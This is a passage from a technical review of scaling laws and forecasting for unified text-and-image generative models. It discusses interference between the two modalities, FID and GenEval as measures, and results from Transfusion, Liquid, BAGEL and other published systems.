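It is uncertain how far this carries over to pretraining. Ma and Narayanan define their four kinds of information relative to a correct label, and their tasks have at most a few hundred thousand examples. They did not test generative training, where the model learns to predict the caption.

### Why diffusion-based studies find less interference

Tong and colleagues, whose models generate images by flow matching, found that images left text perplexity almost unchanged. The mixture law predicts a rise of about 1 per cent when a tenth of the tokens are images and 5 to 6 per cent when half are. The finding and the prediction hardly conflict when the share of images is small, since a difference of 1 per cent is easy to miss.

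For equal mixtures of text and images, the law predicts a 5.4 per cent penalty at 0.76 billion parameters. This is close to the 7 per cent penalty from discrete image tokens in the Transfusion ablation by Zhou and colleagues, at the same model size and amount of text. The penalty with diffusion was only 3 per cent in that ablation, so the training method explains part of the difference.

Separate weights for text and images probably explain more. The models of Tong and colleagues have separate feed-forward layers for each. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, this split turned the harm from very simple images into a gain. The mixture law describes models without such a split. Their experts could have specialised by modality, but on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, the difference between the experts that text and images used was 0.003 in the largest model. Text and images therefore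 competed inside the same experts, which would explain the law's capacity coefficient. The researchers suspect that this lack of specialisation is partly due to a training term that spreads tokens evenly over the experts.

In the law, text interferes with image generation (−0.716), whereas *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* found that every addition of text improved generation, with both discrete codes and continuous vectors. Discrete codes therefore cannot fully explain the interference, and the shared experts are the more likely cause. The measures also differ, because the law predicts the loss on image tokens after a caption, while much of the evidence for a benefit comes from prompt-following scores. Deciding between these explanations would require fitting the same formula to models with and without separate feed-forward layers, on the same data and image tokens.

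## Benchmark scores and forecasts of larger models

The mixture laws predict losses, but developers want to know how well a larger model will answer questions, describe images and generate them. Scores on these tasks may not follow the loss. Some level off while the loss still falls, and some have a minimum or maximum set by the test itself.

### Transfusion's scores at five sizes

Zhou and colleagues published scores for five Transfusion models with linear patch layers, all trained on the same 0.5 trillion tokens. Because the data is constant, compute is proportional to model size N, and the slope between two neighbouring sizes on logarithmic axes is

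slope = |ln(score₂ / score₁)| / ln(N₂ / N₁)

A pure power law would have the same slope at every step. The table gives the slope from the previous size in brackets.

| Transformer parameters | C4 perplexity | Text accuracy, % | FID | CIDEr | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 billion | 14.8 | 44.2 | 37.6 | 6.2 | 20.0 |
| 0.37 billion | 12.0 (0.25) | 47.9 (0.10) | 21.5 (0.67) | 11.1 (0.69) | 22.4 (0.14) |
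| 0.76 billion | 10.4 (0.20) | 51.7 (0.11) | 20.3 (0.08) | 16.0 (0.51) | 24.0 (0.10) |
| 1.4 billion | 9.5 (0.15) | 53.8 (0.07) | 19.4 (0.07) | 19.1 (0.29) | 24.3 (0.02) |
| 7 billion | 7.7 (0.13) | 61.5 (0.08) | 18.6 (0.03) | 27.2 (0.22) | 25.9 (0.04) |

The slope of the perplexity curve falls steadily, halving over the range. FID drops by 43 per cent at the first step, then by only 13 per cent over the next nineteenfold increase in compute. The slope for CIDEr, the captioning score, also falls, but CIDEr still rises by 12 to 16 points per tenfold increase in compute at every step, which is close to a straight line when only the compute axis is logarithmic.

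The bend in perplexity comes from the two floors described earlier, the irreducible loss and the fixed amount of text. With 250 billion text tokens, the Chinchilla formula gives slopes of 0.20, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.08 for the same four steps. These are somewhat lower than the measured slopes but show the same bend, although the formula has no term for images. The formula gives a 7-billion-parameter model a size penalty of 0.18 and a training penalty of 0.26. Adding parameters without adding text can remove only the size penalty, so perplexity could fall by at most 17 per cent. A straight line continued at the last measured slope would pass that limit after a fourfold increase in compute.

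The small FID sample also sets a minimum score, because even two sets of real photographs differ by chance. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) reports an FID of 5.33 between two separate sets of 8,192 real ImageNet images. *What FID Hides* (2026) reports 58.6 with 512 images. The error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the sample size, so these figures suggest a minimum of about 6 to 9 for the 5,000 images behind the table, if MS-COCO photographs behave like ImageNet's. Subtracting 9 from every score raises the last slope only from 0.03 to 0.05, so the small sample explains little of the stall.

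A later run shows how much FID depends on the conditions of training and testing. The 7-billion-parameter model with U-Net layers had an FID of 16.0 after 0.5 trillion tokens. A power law fitted to all five U-Net models predicts about 15 after four times as much compute. When Zhou and colleagues trained that model on 2 trillion tokens, its FID was 6.78. They also added more varied pictures, favoured attractive ones near the end of training, tuned the guidance and used the larger FID sample. The plateau was therefore not a limit on the image quality a transformer of this size can reach, and a curve fitted to the five earlier scores could not have predicted the improvement.

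FID has followed a power law in other studies. *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021) reports that the FID of four image models of different sizes fell along a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes, after a correction for the FID of real images. Their likelihood, which is closer to the training loss, fitted a power law less well. Liang and colleagues also fitted an FID law for diffusion transformers, and it held when extrapolated. However, its predictions were all 25 or above, higher than the range where Transfusion's FID stalled, and it used a different feature network.

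### The universal scaling law

The laws described so far predict a result at the end of training. *Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, predicts a model's whole training curve before it is trained. It combines two regularities that hold when every model has the same number of training tokens per parameter.

The first is the familiar end-point law, in which the final loss depends on compute:

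L_end = E + A·C^−α

The second is called scaling collapse. Training curves of different model sizes coincide once each is rescaled by its own final loss. If x is the fraction of training completed, the shared curve is

Φ(x) = (L(x) − L₀) / (L_end − L₀)

where L₀ is a fitted offset. Φ equals 1 at the end of training and is larger before it. Putting the two together gives the loss at any point of any run:

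L(x) = L₀ + Φ(x) · (E + A·C^−α − L₀)

Suppose L₀ is 1.5 and a small model had a loss of 2.7 halfway through training and 2.5 at the end. Then Φ(0.5) is 1.2/1.0 = 1.2. If the end-point law predicts a final loss of 2.3 for a larger model, its loss halfway through should be 1.5 + 1.2 × 0.8 = 2.46.

Therefore, the loss at any fixed fraction x of training follows a power law in compute with the same exponent α, but with a floor and multiplier that depend on x.

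Bu and colleagues explain the shared shape of the loss curves with a theory of convex optimisation, which describes descent into a single smooth valley. Part of the remaining loss exists because the parameters have not yet reached the minimum, and it shrinks as the sum of the learning rates used so far grows. Another part comes from the noise of random batches and is proportional to the current learning rate. Both parts depend on the shape of the learning-rate schedule, so models with the same schedule shape can share one curve. The peak learning rate and the weight decay (a pull on the parameters towards zero) should each shrink as 1/√T, where T is the number of training steps.

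The argument also relies on the assumption that the balance between distance and noise is the same for every model size in the family. Bu and colleagues acknowledge that convexity does not guarantee this. If the assumption is false, the curves may not coincide.

Their recipe also requires a fixed optimiser and schedule shape, and models that are large enough, for example at least 2 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter or 1 billion at 100. The five Transfusion models in the table above do not qualify, because they all trained on the same number of tokens regardless of size.

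### The law in unified models

Bu and colleagues tested the law on unified models, following the design of Tong and colleagues. The models had 1.5, 2.5, 3.6 and 8 billion active parameters and trained on 100 tokens per active parameter, so the largest used about 28 times the compute of the smallest. One series of models was dense, and the other had split feed-forward layers, which brought its largest model to 14 billion parameters in total.

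The curves collapsed for the text loss, the image loss and their weighted sum, in both series. They also collapsed for these scores:

- C4 perplexity
- average accuracy on eight multiple-choice text benchmarks
- answers to open questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA
- DPG, GenEval and FID for generated images

There were a few exceptions on single benchmarks, such as the smallest split model on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

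For benchmark scores, Bu and colleagues use the same formula with a different end-point law for each metric. For example, they first transform accuracy to stretch the scale near its floor and ceiling, then apply the power law to the result. This matters because a raw percentage cannot keep growing as a power of compute.

These results are fits, and the paper's main text and appendices contain no forecast of a unified model left out of the fitting and no error figure for the unified runs. Each series has only four model sizes with which to fit the three constants in the end-point law for loss. Intermediate checkpoints reduce noise but don't add points along the compute axis, because the fitting method combines all the checkpoints of a run into one corrected estimate of its final loss.

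Collapse also provides little evidence about whether a score will improve with model size. If four models of different sizes all ended with an FID of 19 and approached it along the same path, their curves would collapse perfectly. A developer can use the shared shape to predict a run's final score early in training, but only the end-point law predicts whether a larger model will finish with a better score.

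Tong and colleagues also fitted curves with a floor to perplexity, FID and DPG, choosing for each floor the value that fitted best. These curves, too, describe the range of compute they tested. A floor estimated this way is uncertain when the largest models are still far above it.

### Forecasts of language models left out of the fit

Bu and colleagues made their held-out forecasts for language models. In the first, they fitted the law to models of 1.18 to 4.16 billion parameters and predicted the entire loss curve of a 7-billion-parameter model. The error stayed below 0.5 per cent and averaged 0.16 per cent. Without the fitted offset and a correction for the first few hundred steps, the average error was 1.06 per cent. The extrapolation covered less than a threefold increase in compute, since compute grows with the square of model size at a fixed number of tokens per parameter.

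The second forecast reached much further. Microsoft AI had published a series of mixture-of-experts models with up to about 7 billion active parameters, and then MAI-Base-2, with 2.8 trillion parameters in total and 80 billion active. MAI-Base-2 trained on 50 trillion tokens, which is about 130 times the compute of the largest model in the series. Microsoft's end-point law is

L = 0.696 + 0.428 · (C / 10²²)^−0.177

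By the 6ND formula, training MAI-Base-2 took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, for which the scaling law predicts a final loss of 0.80. This forecast was within 0.3 per cent of the measured final loss, and the error at held-out checkpoints was at most 0.68 per cent. Only 0.11 nats of the final loss lie above the floor, the part of the loss that more compute can't remove. The 0.3 per cent error is about 2 per cent of those 0.11 nats, which is still very accurate.

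The forecast was less blind than the 130-fold figure suggests, because Bu and colleagues fitted the shared curve to the small models together with the first three of MAI-Base-2's 95 checkpoints, all from before 23 per cent of training. Φ equals 1 at the end of a run, so the final loss tests Microsoft's end-point law and not the shared curve. A developer could use the method to check a large run in its first quarter, but would need the end-point law before starting it.

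Even on the data used to fit the law, errors are larger for small models. Bu and colleagues applied the law to ten public language models from the DataDecide collection, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. For models trained on one of its datasets, Dolma 1.7, the average deviation was between 0.3 and 1.3 per cent depending on the test text, and the largest deviation was nearly 7 per cent.

### Predicting accuracy from compute

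Researchers have often forecast benchmark accuracy in two stages, first predicting the loss from compute and then the accuracy from the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a study from Apple, skip the middle step. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, they model the accuracy Q as

−ln Q = A / C^α

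This formula gives the S-shaped curve seen on many benchmarks, where accuracy rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again near 100 per cent. If a model answers 60 per cent correctly, −ln Q is 0.51. With an exponent of 0.2, ten times the compute multiplies −ln Q by 0.63, and accuracy rises to 72 per cent. Another tenfold increase raises it to 82 per cent.

On multiple-choice tests, guessing already earns some points, so Q must first be rescaled:

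Q′ = (Q − Q_chance) / (1 − Q_chance)

Krajewski and colleagues estimated Q_chance by training ten tiny models and averaging their scores. They ran 130 experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters trained on up to 350 billion tokens. They fitted the formula to runs between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, then predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times more compute than the largest of those runs.

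The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, or 4.7 per cent of the score. The error varied widely between benchmarks. It was half a point on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A more flexible curve with a bend did about as well overall, with an average error of 2.5 points.

In a separate comparison, two-stage forecasts, which predict a model's loss and then use it to predict accuracy, had an average relative error of 6.4 to 6.7 per cent, against 2.0 per cent for the direct formula. Loss and accuracy were closely related in the models that Krajewski and colleagues trained, but small errors in predicted loss led to larger errors in predicted accuracy.

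A second weakness of the two-stage method is that, in image generation, the link between loss and score depends on the model family. Fan and colleagues found that validation loss correlated strongly with both FID and GenEval in their best text-to-image family, which used continuous tokens in random order. But in the family closest to Chameleon, scores stopped improving while the loss kept falling.

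To cover other ratios of tokens to parameters, Krajewski and colleagues replace compute with separate penalties for size and data:

−ln Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

This formula is the Chinchilla formula without its floor. It assumes that a model with unlimited resources would answer every question correctly. Some benchmarks contain mislabelled or ambiguous questions that make this assumption false, and a variant adds a ceiling below 100 per cent. For runs not used in the fit, including those with 160 tokens per parameter, the error was 1.8 points.

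The coefficients depend on the training data. Models trained only on C4 web text scored at chance on mathematics and code, although the formula still fitted their general-knowledge scores. This dependence seriously limits the formula's use for unified models, because changing the share of images or captions also changes the training data. Krajewski and colleagues did not test multimodal or mixture-of-experts models. They also warn that forecasts are brittle below a minimum amount of compute, which varies by task.

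### FID as a quantity to forecast

A forecast of FID is useful only if a lower FID still means better images. FID compares only the mean and covariance of image features, and *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) points out that two quite different distributions can have the same mean and covariance. Replacing the usual feature network with a newer one such as DINOv2 does not fix this.

In *What FID Hides*, researchers started from random noise and adjusted 512 images until their feature mean and covariance matched those of ImageNet. The images still looked like noise to a person, but their FID was 24.7, a lower and therefore better score than the 58.6 for real photographs. The experiment shows that FID can fail but not how often it does, because ordinary image generators do not optimise these statistics directly and 512 images are very few.

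Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, found that FID can fail in normal use. They generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and raised the number of denoising steps from 15 to 50, which generally improved individual images according to ImageReward, a model of human preference. FID also improved on two face datasets, but it got worse on MS-COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet.

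How FID responds to extra steps on a dataset depends on how spread out the reference photographs are. Faces cluster tightly, and FID there mostly tracks how realistic each picture is. On varied collections, a generator scores better if it covers the whole range of real images, even if individual pictures are somewhat worse. Lee and Pak report that the density of the reference set explains 71 per cent of the variation between datasets in this response, based on a regression over only six datasets. The finding held with DINOv2 features and with another distance measure.

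Transfusion's FID is measured against MS-COCO, so its stall at larger model sizes could partly hide improvements in individual images. Over the last increase in model size, the CLIP score rose from 24.3 to 25.9 while FID barely changed. But Lee and Pak varied the number of denoising steps in one model, not model size, so their result makes this explanation plausible but doesn't establish it.

Image generators can now get a better FID than real images do. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured an FID of 1.68 for real ImageNet validation images against the training images. Many recent generators score 1.5 or lower, although people can still tell their pictures from photographs. By using FID as a training loss, Yang and colleagues brought a one-step generator down to 0.72. When they computed the loss with newer feature networks, the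 generated images looked better but had a worse FID.

Setting the floor of an FID curve at the value for real images, as in the 2021 study of diffusion models, would put it too high for ImageNet. Yang and colleagues propose dividing a model's distance from the training images by the distance for real validation images, and averaging this ratio over six feature networks. Real validation images therefore score 1. Their best model scored 1.89 and other published generators did worse, so this measure can still show improvement.

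### GenEval as a quantity to forecast

GenEval's automatic scoring makes the highest achievable score too low. The benchmark has 553 short prompts about objects, colours, counts and positions. An object detector trained on MS-COCO photographs looks for the requested objects, and CLIP checks the colours. When GenEval was released, this scoring agreed with human judgements on 83 per cent of images.

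Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, collected more than 23,000 human judgements on images from eight models released since 2022. Four of them show the drift, here without rewriting of the prompts:

| Model | GenEval score | Human score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 |
| Bagel, with reasoning | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 |
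| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 |

Between Stable Diffusion XL and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the automatic score rose by 22 points and the human score by 37. A trend fitted to the automatic scores would therefore underestimate the improvement in human scores by about two fifths. The automatic judge also ranks Bagel above Gemini, but people rank Gemini higher. With longer, rewritten prompts, the four strongest models reached human scores of 95 to 97 per cent, so larger models could improve on them by at most 3 to 5 points.

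*EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for making generated images follow prompts, includes a similar check, again with a model as the judge. GenEval marked 227 of the method's images as wrong, and a separate model, GPT-5.5, judged 190 of them correct. The check covered only images that GenEval had rejected, so it could not find images that GenEval wrongly accepted.

The drift probably matters less for most unified models in scaling studies, which usually score between 15 and 70 per cent on GenEval. In the human study, the gap was 2 to 3 points for the two models that scored 45 and 54 per cent, and 5 to 10 points for the three that scored between 63 and 70 per cent. The study included no model that scored below 45 per cent and none of the small unified models used in scaling research. GenEval 2, a harder successor, has 800 prompts that each combine 3 to 10 elements. The best of the eight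 models tested got every element right on only 35.8 per cent of the prompts, which leaves more room to measure progress.

### How far a forecast can reach

Transfusion's five models allow a small test of forecasting in a unified model. Trends fitted to the four smaller models can be used to predict the scores of the 7-billion-parameter model, which used five times the compute of the next largest. The table compares predictions from a straight line on logarithmic axes with those from a curve better suited to each score.

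| Score at 7 billion parameters | Straight line | Better-suited curve | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 perplexity | 6.7 | 8.0 | 7.7 |
| Text accuracy, % | 62.9 | 62.8 | 61.5 |
| FID | 11.0 | 19.7 | 18.6 |
| CIDEr | 47.9 | 29.0 | 27.2 |

The better-suited curve for perplexity adds a floor to the loss and uses the Chinchilla exponent for model size. For FID, it is a power law with a floor. For CIDEr, it is a straight line when the score itself is plotted against the logarithm of compute. For accuracy, it is the formula of Krajewski and colleagues, corrected for chance. These curves are off by 2 to 7 per cent, while the straight lines they replace for FID and CIDEr are off by 41 and 76 per cent.

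The second column is optimistic because the fifth score was already known when the curves were chosen. Before the largest run, the four smaller models' CIDEr scores could not have proved that the curve that forecast 29 was right and the one that forecast 48 was wrong. A forecaster should therefore fit several plausible curves and report the range between them. Refitting without the smallest model is another useful check. For FID, it moves the straight-line forecast from 11 to 17.

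If the data mix stays the same, a reasonable error margin for forecasting a unified model's text performance over about five times the compute is 4 per cent in perplexity and 2 points in average accuracy. Single benchmarks can be off by 5 points or more. The 130-fold forecast of MAI-Base-2 suggests that loss can be extrapolated much further when a developer has a well-tuned series of models at a fixed number of tokens per parameter, but such long extrapolation has been shown only for language models. The held-out tests of the mixture law include a larger unified model, but they cover losses, not benchmark scores.

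Image scores support shorter forecasts. FID can be extrapolated over a similar fivefold range only while the reference images, sample size, guidance and training data all stay fixed, because a change in any of them can outweigh the effect of model size. The trend in GenEval is usable while scores are below about 60 per cent. Above that, a developer needs human judgements or a harder benchmark, because the automatic score can level off while the images are still improving.

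## Models built on pretrained language models, and published systems

Most controlled studies so far trained their models from random parameters. Developers of released unified models usually start from a pretrained language model, add image layers or image tokens, and continue training on text and images together. This saves the compute needed to train a language model from scratch, but the final scores reflect both the skills the model already had and the effects of joint training.

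The loss of a model built on a pretrained language model depends on its size, the tokens used in pretraining, and the tokens used in later training. If the small and large models were pretrained differently, a curve of score against size partly reflects that difference. To isolate the effect of training on images, researchers need a control that starts from the same language model and continues training on text alone.

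### Liquid: further training from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters

*Liquid* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) followed Chameleon in adding the 8,192 codes of its image tokenizer to a language model's vocabulary. A 512 × 512 image takes 1,024 codes. The study started from language models of six sizes from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and trained three versions of each. One was trained on 30 million text samples (about 60 billion tokens), one on 30 million captioned images (about 30 billion image tokens), and one on both, with the first two serving as controls for the third.

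In the mixed versions, validation loss on images fell smoothly as models grew and trained longer. Wu, Jiang and colleagues also measured VQAScore, which uses a model that answers questions about pictures to judge whether an image matches its prompt, and found that it rose steadily as the loss fell. At equal training FLOPs, the smaller models were ahead at first, but the larger ones finished better. The researchers describe loss as following a power law with compute, but don't give an exponent or a floor for the loss.

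Fan and colleagues had found that prompt-following stopped improving at about 1 billion parameters in image generators that, like Liquid, predicted discrete codes in a fixed order. Liquid's scores kept rising, possibly because its language models could already interpret prompts.

The table compares the text-only and mixed versions. The average covers the five benchmarks that Wu, Jiang and colleagues use to measure language ability. MMLU is a separate set of exam questions in 57 subjects.

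| Starting model | Average, text only, % | Average, text and images, % | MMLU, text only, % | MMLU, text and images, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion | 55.8 | 50.8 | 27.2 | 24.5 |
| Gemma, 7 billion | 71.2 | 70.9 | 55.5 | 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 70.1 | 68.8 | 64.9 | 62.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 74.7 | 74.5 | 68.0 | 66.5 |

Wu, Jiang and colleagues conclude that the harm to text gradually disappears as models grow. The average drop in text scores mostly fits this, shrinking from 4.9 points at 1 billion parameters to 0.2 at 32 billion. But the two 7-billion-parameter models drop by 0.3 and 1.4 points, so the model family matters about as much as making a model more than four times larger. On MMLU, the largest model still drops by 1.5 points. The smallest model's MMLU scores are close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so they are a poor measure of interference.

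Further training can also damage a language model without any images. The paper lists an MMLU score of 62.6 for the original Gemma model and 55.5 for the version trained further on text alone. If the two scores come from comparable tests, the further training lowered the score by about 7 points, far more than adding images did.

Text training also interfered with images. At every size, the mixed version had higher image loss than the version trained only on captioned images. The harm to VQAScore shrank in larger models, but Wu, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly because the score approaches its ceiling.

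In another Liquid experiment, the researchers started with 10 million samples each of text, image generation and image understanding, then doubled one of the two image tasks. Extra generation data raised accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, from 60.7 to 64.5, while extra understanding data raised it to 63.5. Extra understanding data also improved FID from 19.9 to 14.9. The researchers describe this as mutual benefit between the tasks, whereas *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* found that generation data had little effect on understanding. Liquid's image codes start as untrained vocabulary entries, so the models may have just needed more training on them. That would explain why generation data helped question answering more than understanding data did.

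A sweep of this kind can show whether larger language models adapt to images better under one recipe. It can't establish how loss depends on N, D and C, because the model family, text tokenizer and initial training change along with size. Every mixed version received the same new data, so the sweep can't show the best balance between size and tokens. The 90 billion new tokens are far fewer than the 15 trillion Meta used to train Llama 3 8B. Wu, Jiang and colleagues report a hundredfold saving in training cost over Chameleon, but that figure leaves out the compute used to pretrain the language models.

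### Whether a late start changes the outcome

Training from scratch lets researchers control when a model first learns from images. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, researchers trained models with 1.5 billion active parameters on 1 trillion tokens each. Each model trained on text alone for the first 0 to 800 billion tokens, then on equal parts text and visual data for the rest.

| Text-only tokens at the start | Text tokens in total | Visual tokens in total |
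|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 billion | 500 billion |
| 200 billion | 600 billion | 400 billion |
| 400 billion | 700 billion | 300 billion |
| 600 billion | 800 billion | 200 billion |
| 800 billion | 900 billion | 100 billion |

A longer text phase improved text perplexity and accuracy, though the gains had almost stopped between 600 and 800 billion tokens. Every measure of image generation and most scores on questions about images fell steeply. The researchers attribute the decline to the late start on visual data, but the models that started latest were also trained on only a fifth as much of it, so the experiment can't separate the two causes.

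A larger experiment comes closer to doing so. It compares the balanced run of the 13.5-billion-parameter expert model, which learned from images throughout its 2 trillion tokens, with a run of the same design that began with text alone and received the same amount of visual data, packed more densely, after the first 60 per cent of training.

| Measure | Images from the start | Images after 60% of training |
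|---|---|---|
| Text perplexity | 11.97 | 12.25 |
| Text accuracy, % | 52.9 | 51.8 |
| Questions about images, average, % | 41.4 | 40.7 |
| Questions about text and charts in images, % | 25.2 | 26.2 |
| GenEval | 0.467 | 0.471 |
| Diffusion loss | 0.261 | 0.269 |

The late start now makes perplexity only 2 per cent worse. It lowers scores on questions about images by less than a point, and two of the scores are slightly better with it. Much of the steep decline in the first experiment therefore probably came from having fewer visual tokens. The matching is not fully clear, however, because half of 2 trillion tokens is 1 trillion, and only 800 billion remain after 60 per cent of the run. The counts may be approximate, or the researchers may measure progress in some other way.

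They also tested whether a model can learn language, image understanding and image generation one after another. They tried all six orders, using 1 trillion tokens split 50, 25 and 25 per cent. Joint training did better on the visual tasks than any of these orders, including those that, like human infants, began with vision. Mixing in 12.5 per cent of data from earlier stages reduced forgetting a little but still left a large gap with joint training.

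The researchers tested how delaying visual training changes the network. They took models trained on 0 to 800 billion text tokens and trained each on the same 200 billion additional tokens, half text and half visual. The image feed-forward layers started from random values in every run. In models with more text pretraining, these layers produced weaker activations, and the models directed less attention to image tokens. The researchers call this "vision laziness" and suggest that a well-trained language model relies on its knowledge of text instead of using the image. The measurements fit that explanation, but they describe how active the layers are, and weaker activations are not always worse.

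These experiments count the text phase toward the late-starting model's training budget. A developer who downloads a finished language model doesn't have to run that phase, so starting from one can still be the best use of a limited budget. It is also uncertain whether the effect keeps growing beyond 800 billion text tokens, about a twentieth of what Llama 3 8B trained on.

### Transfusion's largest run beside other models

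Zhou and colleagues trained their largest Transfusion model from scratch, so its scores do not depend on an earlier language model. Half of its 2 trillion tokens were text, and the other half came from about five passes over 692 million image-caption pairs. They compared it with published results for other models:

| Model | Parameters, billions | Frozen text encoder, billions | Text tokens | Images | Text accuracy, % | FID | GenEval |
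|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 7 | – | 1.4 trillion | – | 66.1 | – | – |
| Llama 2 | 7 | – | 2.0 trillion | – | 66.3 | – | – |
| Chameleon | 7 | – | 6.0 trillion | 3.5 billion | 67.1 | 26.74 | 0.39 |
| Imagen | 2.6 | 4.7 | – | 5.0 billion | – | 7.27 | – |
| DALL-E 2 | 4.2 | 1.0 | – | 2.6 billion | – | 10.39 | 0.52 |
| SDXL | 2.6 | 0.8 | – | 1.6 billion | – | – | 0.55 |
| DeepFloyd | 5.5 | 4.7 | – | 7.5 billion | – | 6.66 | 0.61 |
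| Stable Diffusion 3 | 8 | 4.7 | – | 2.0 billion | – | – | 0.68 |
| Transfusion | 7.3 | – | 1.0 trillion | 3.5 billion | 66.1 | 6.78 | 0.63 |

The comparison with Llama 2 is the most informative, because Transfusion's text came from the same corpus. By the 6ND formula, training either model took between 8 and 9 × 10²² FLOPs. Transfusion was trained on half as much text and scored only 0.2 points lower, while also learning to generate images. In the controlled ablation at 0.76 billion parameters, adding diffusion lowered the score by 2.0 points. The smaller gap with Llama 2 could mean that interference shrinks as models grow, but Transfusion and Llama 2 also differ in training recipe.

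The image scores are harder to compare. Stable Diffusion 3 was trained on synthetic captions, which had raised GenEval from 0.433 to 0.498 in a smaller test. That gain is larger than Stable Diffusion 3's lead over Transfusion. Parti, a 20-billion-parameter model that Zhou and colleagues also list, reached an FID of 7.23 by generating 16 images for each prompt and using another model to choose among them. The systems also differ in their frozen text encoders. A curve of score against size drawn through these rows would mix these effects with the effect of size. The table shows, however, that one network can perform nearly as well as separate text and image models of similar size.

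### What developers of released systems disclose

Four reports from 2025 describe large unified models built on language models, but none includes a sweep over pretraining model size or compute. *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents ByteDance's BAGEL, and *Show-o2* (Xie, Yang and Shou, 2025) describes a model from the National University of Singapore and ByteDance. The other two are Tencent's *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) and *Emu3.5* (2025), from the Chinese research institute BAAI.

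| System | Starting model | Parameters | Disclosed pretraining data | Sizes reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | Qwen2.5 | 7 billion active, 14 billion total | 5.1 trillion tokens | 1.5 and 7 billion active |
| Show-o2 | Qwen2.5-Instruct | 1.5 or 7 billion in the language model | 66 million image-text pairs, plus video and mixed documents | 1.5 and 7 billion |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | Hunyuan-A13B | 13 billion active, 80 billion total | Nearly 5 billion images; no token total | One |
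| Emu3.5 | Qwen3 | 34.1 billion | 13.8 trillion tokens | One |

The differences between the two sizes of BAGEL and of Show-o2 reflect their language models more than joint training. On MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images, BAGEL improves from 43.2 to 55.3 per cent and Show-o2 from 37.1 to 48.9, a gain of about 12 points each. InternVL2.5, which does not generate images, gains about the same between 1.8 and 7 billion parameters, from 43.6 to 56.0. The two Show-o2 models are also not independent, because Xie and colleagues reused the small model's image-generating layers in the large one.

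Deng and colleagues also plot BAGEL's scores against the number of training tokens and record when each reaches 85 per cent of its peak:

| Ability | Tokens needed for 85% of peak |
|---|---|
| Questions about images | 0.18 trillion |
| Image generation (GenEval) | 0.68 trillion |
| Ordinary image editing | 2.64 trillion |
| Editing that requires reasoning | 3.61 trillion |

The paper describes the late abilities as emerging, meaning absent early in training and present later. The early success on image questions is unsurprising because the model began with a trained language model and a pretrained image encoder. The score for editing with reasoning rose from 15 to 45 after about 3 trillion tokens. By then training had entered a second stage with higher image resolution, and the share of documents that interleave text with images or video frames had risen from 25 to 45 per cent. The improvement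 may therefore come from better data as well as from more of it.

Small experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model guided BAGEL's data mixture. Raising generation from 50 to 80 per cent of the multimodal samples steadily lowered the image loss and had no consistent effect on the text loss, so Deng and colleagues weighted the mixture heavily towards generation. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* instead recommends a 70/25/5 mixture that gives generation the smallest share. The recommendations differ partly because Deng and colleagues judged by loss, while the other study gave weight to prompt-following and question answering, for which a small amount of generation data was enough.

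BAAI reports that Emu3.5's validation losses on nine data sets fell throughout the first 10.3 trillion tokens of pretraining, and interprets this as continued improvement with more compute. However, the losses come from a single run whose learning rate was still falling, so a checkpoint partway through isn't equivalent to a shorter run that finished. By the 6ND formula, all of Emu3.5's pretraining took about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, nearly 3,000 times the amount of compute at which Tong and colleagues compared unified and single-purpose models.

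Tencent trained HunyuanImage 3.0 in four stages, raising the image resolution from 256 to 1,024 pixels and changing the tasks along the way, so even its training curve would combine the effects of several changes. Across 1,000 image prompts, text and image tokens used increasingly different experts in the deeper layers. The experts in the models behind the mixture law hardly specialised, so that law's penalty for shared capacity may not apply to HunyuanImage 3.0.

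Newer systems add more design variety. *G²TR* (2026) describes InternVL-U, a 4-billion-parameter model that adds a specialised image-generation head to an existing multimodal language model. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) tests BAGEL, Show-o2, SenseNova-U1, Liquid, Janus-Pro and HunyuanImage 3.0. Testing such a group can show whether a behaviour appears across designs, but the models differ in too many ways for their scores to lie on one scaling curve.
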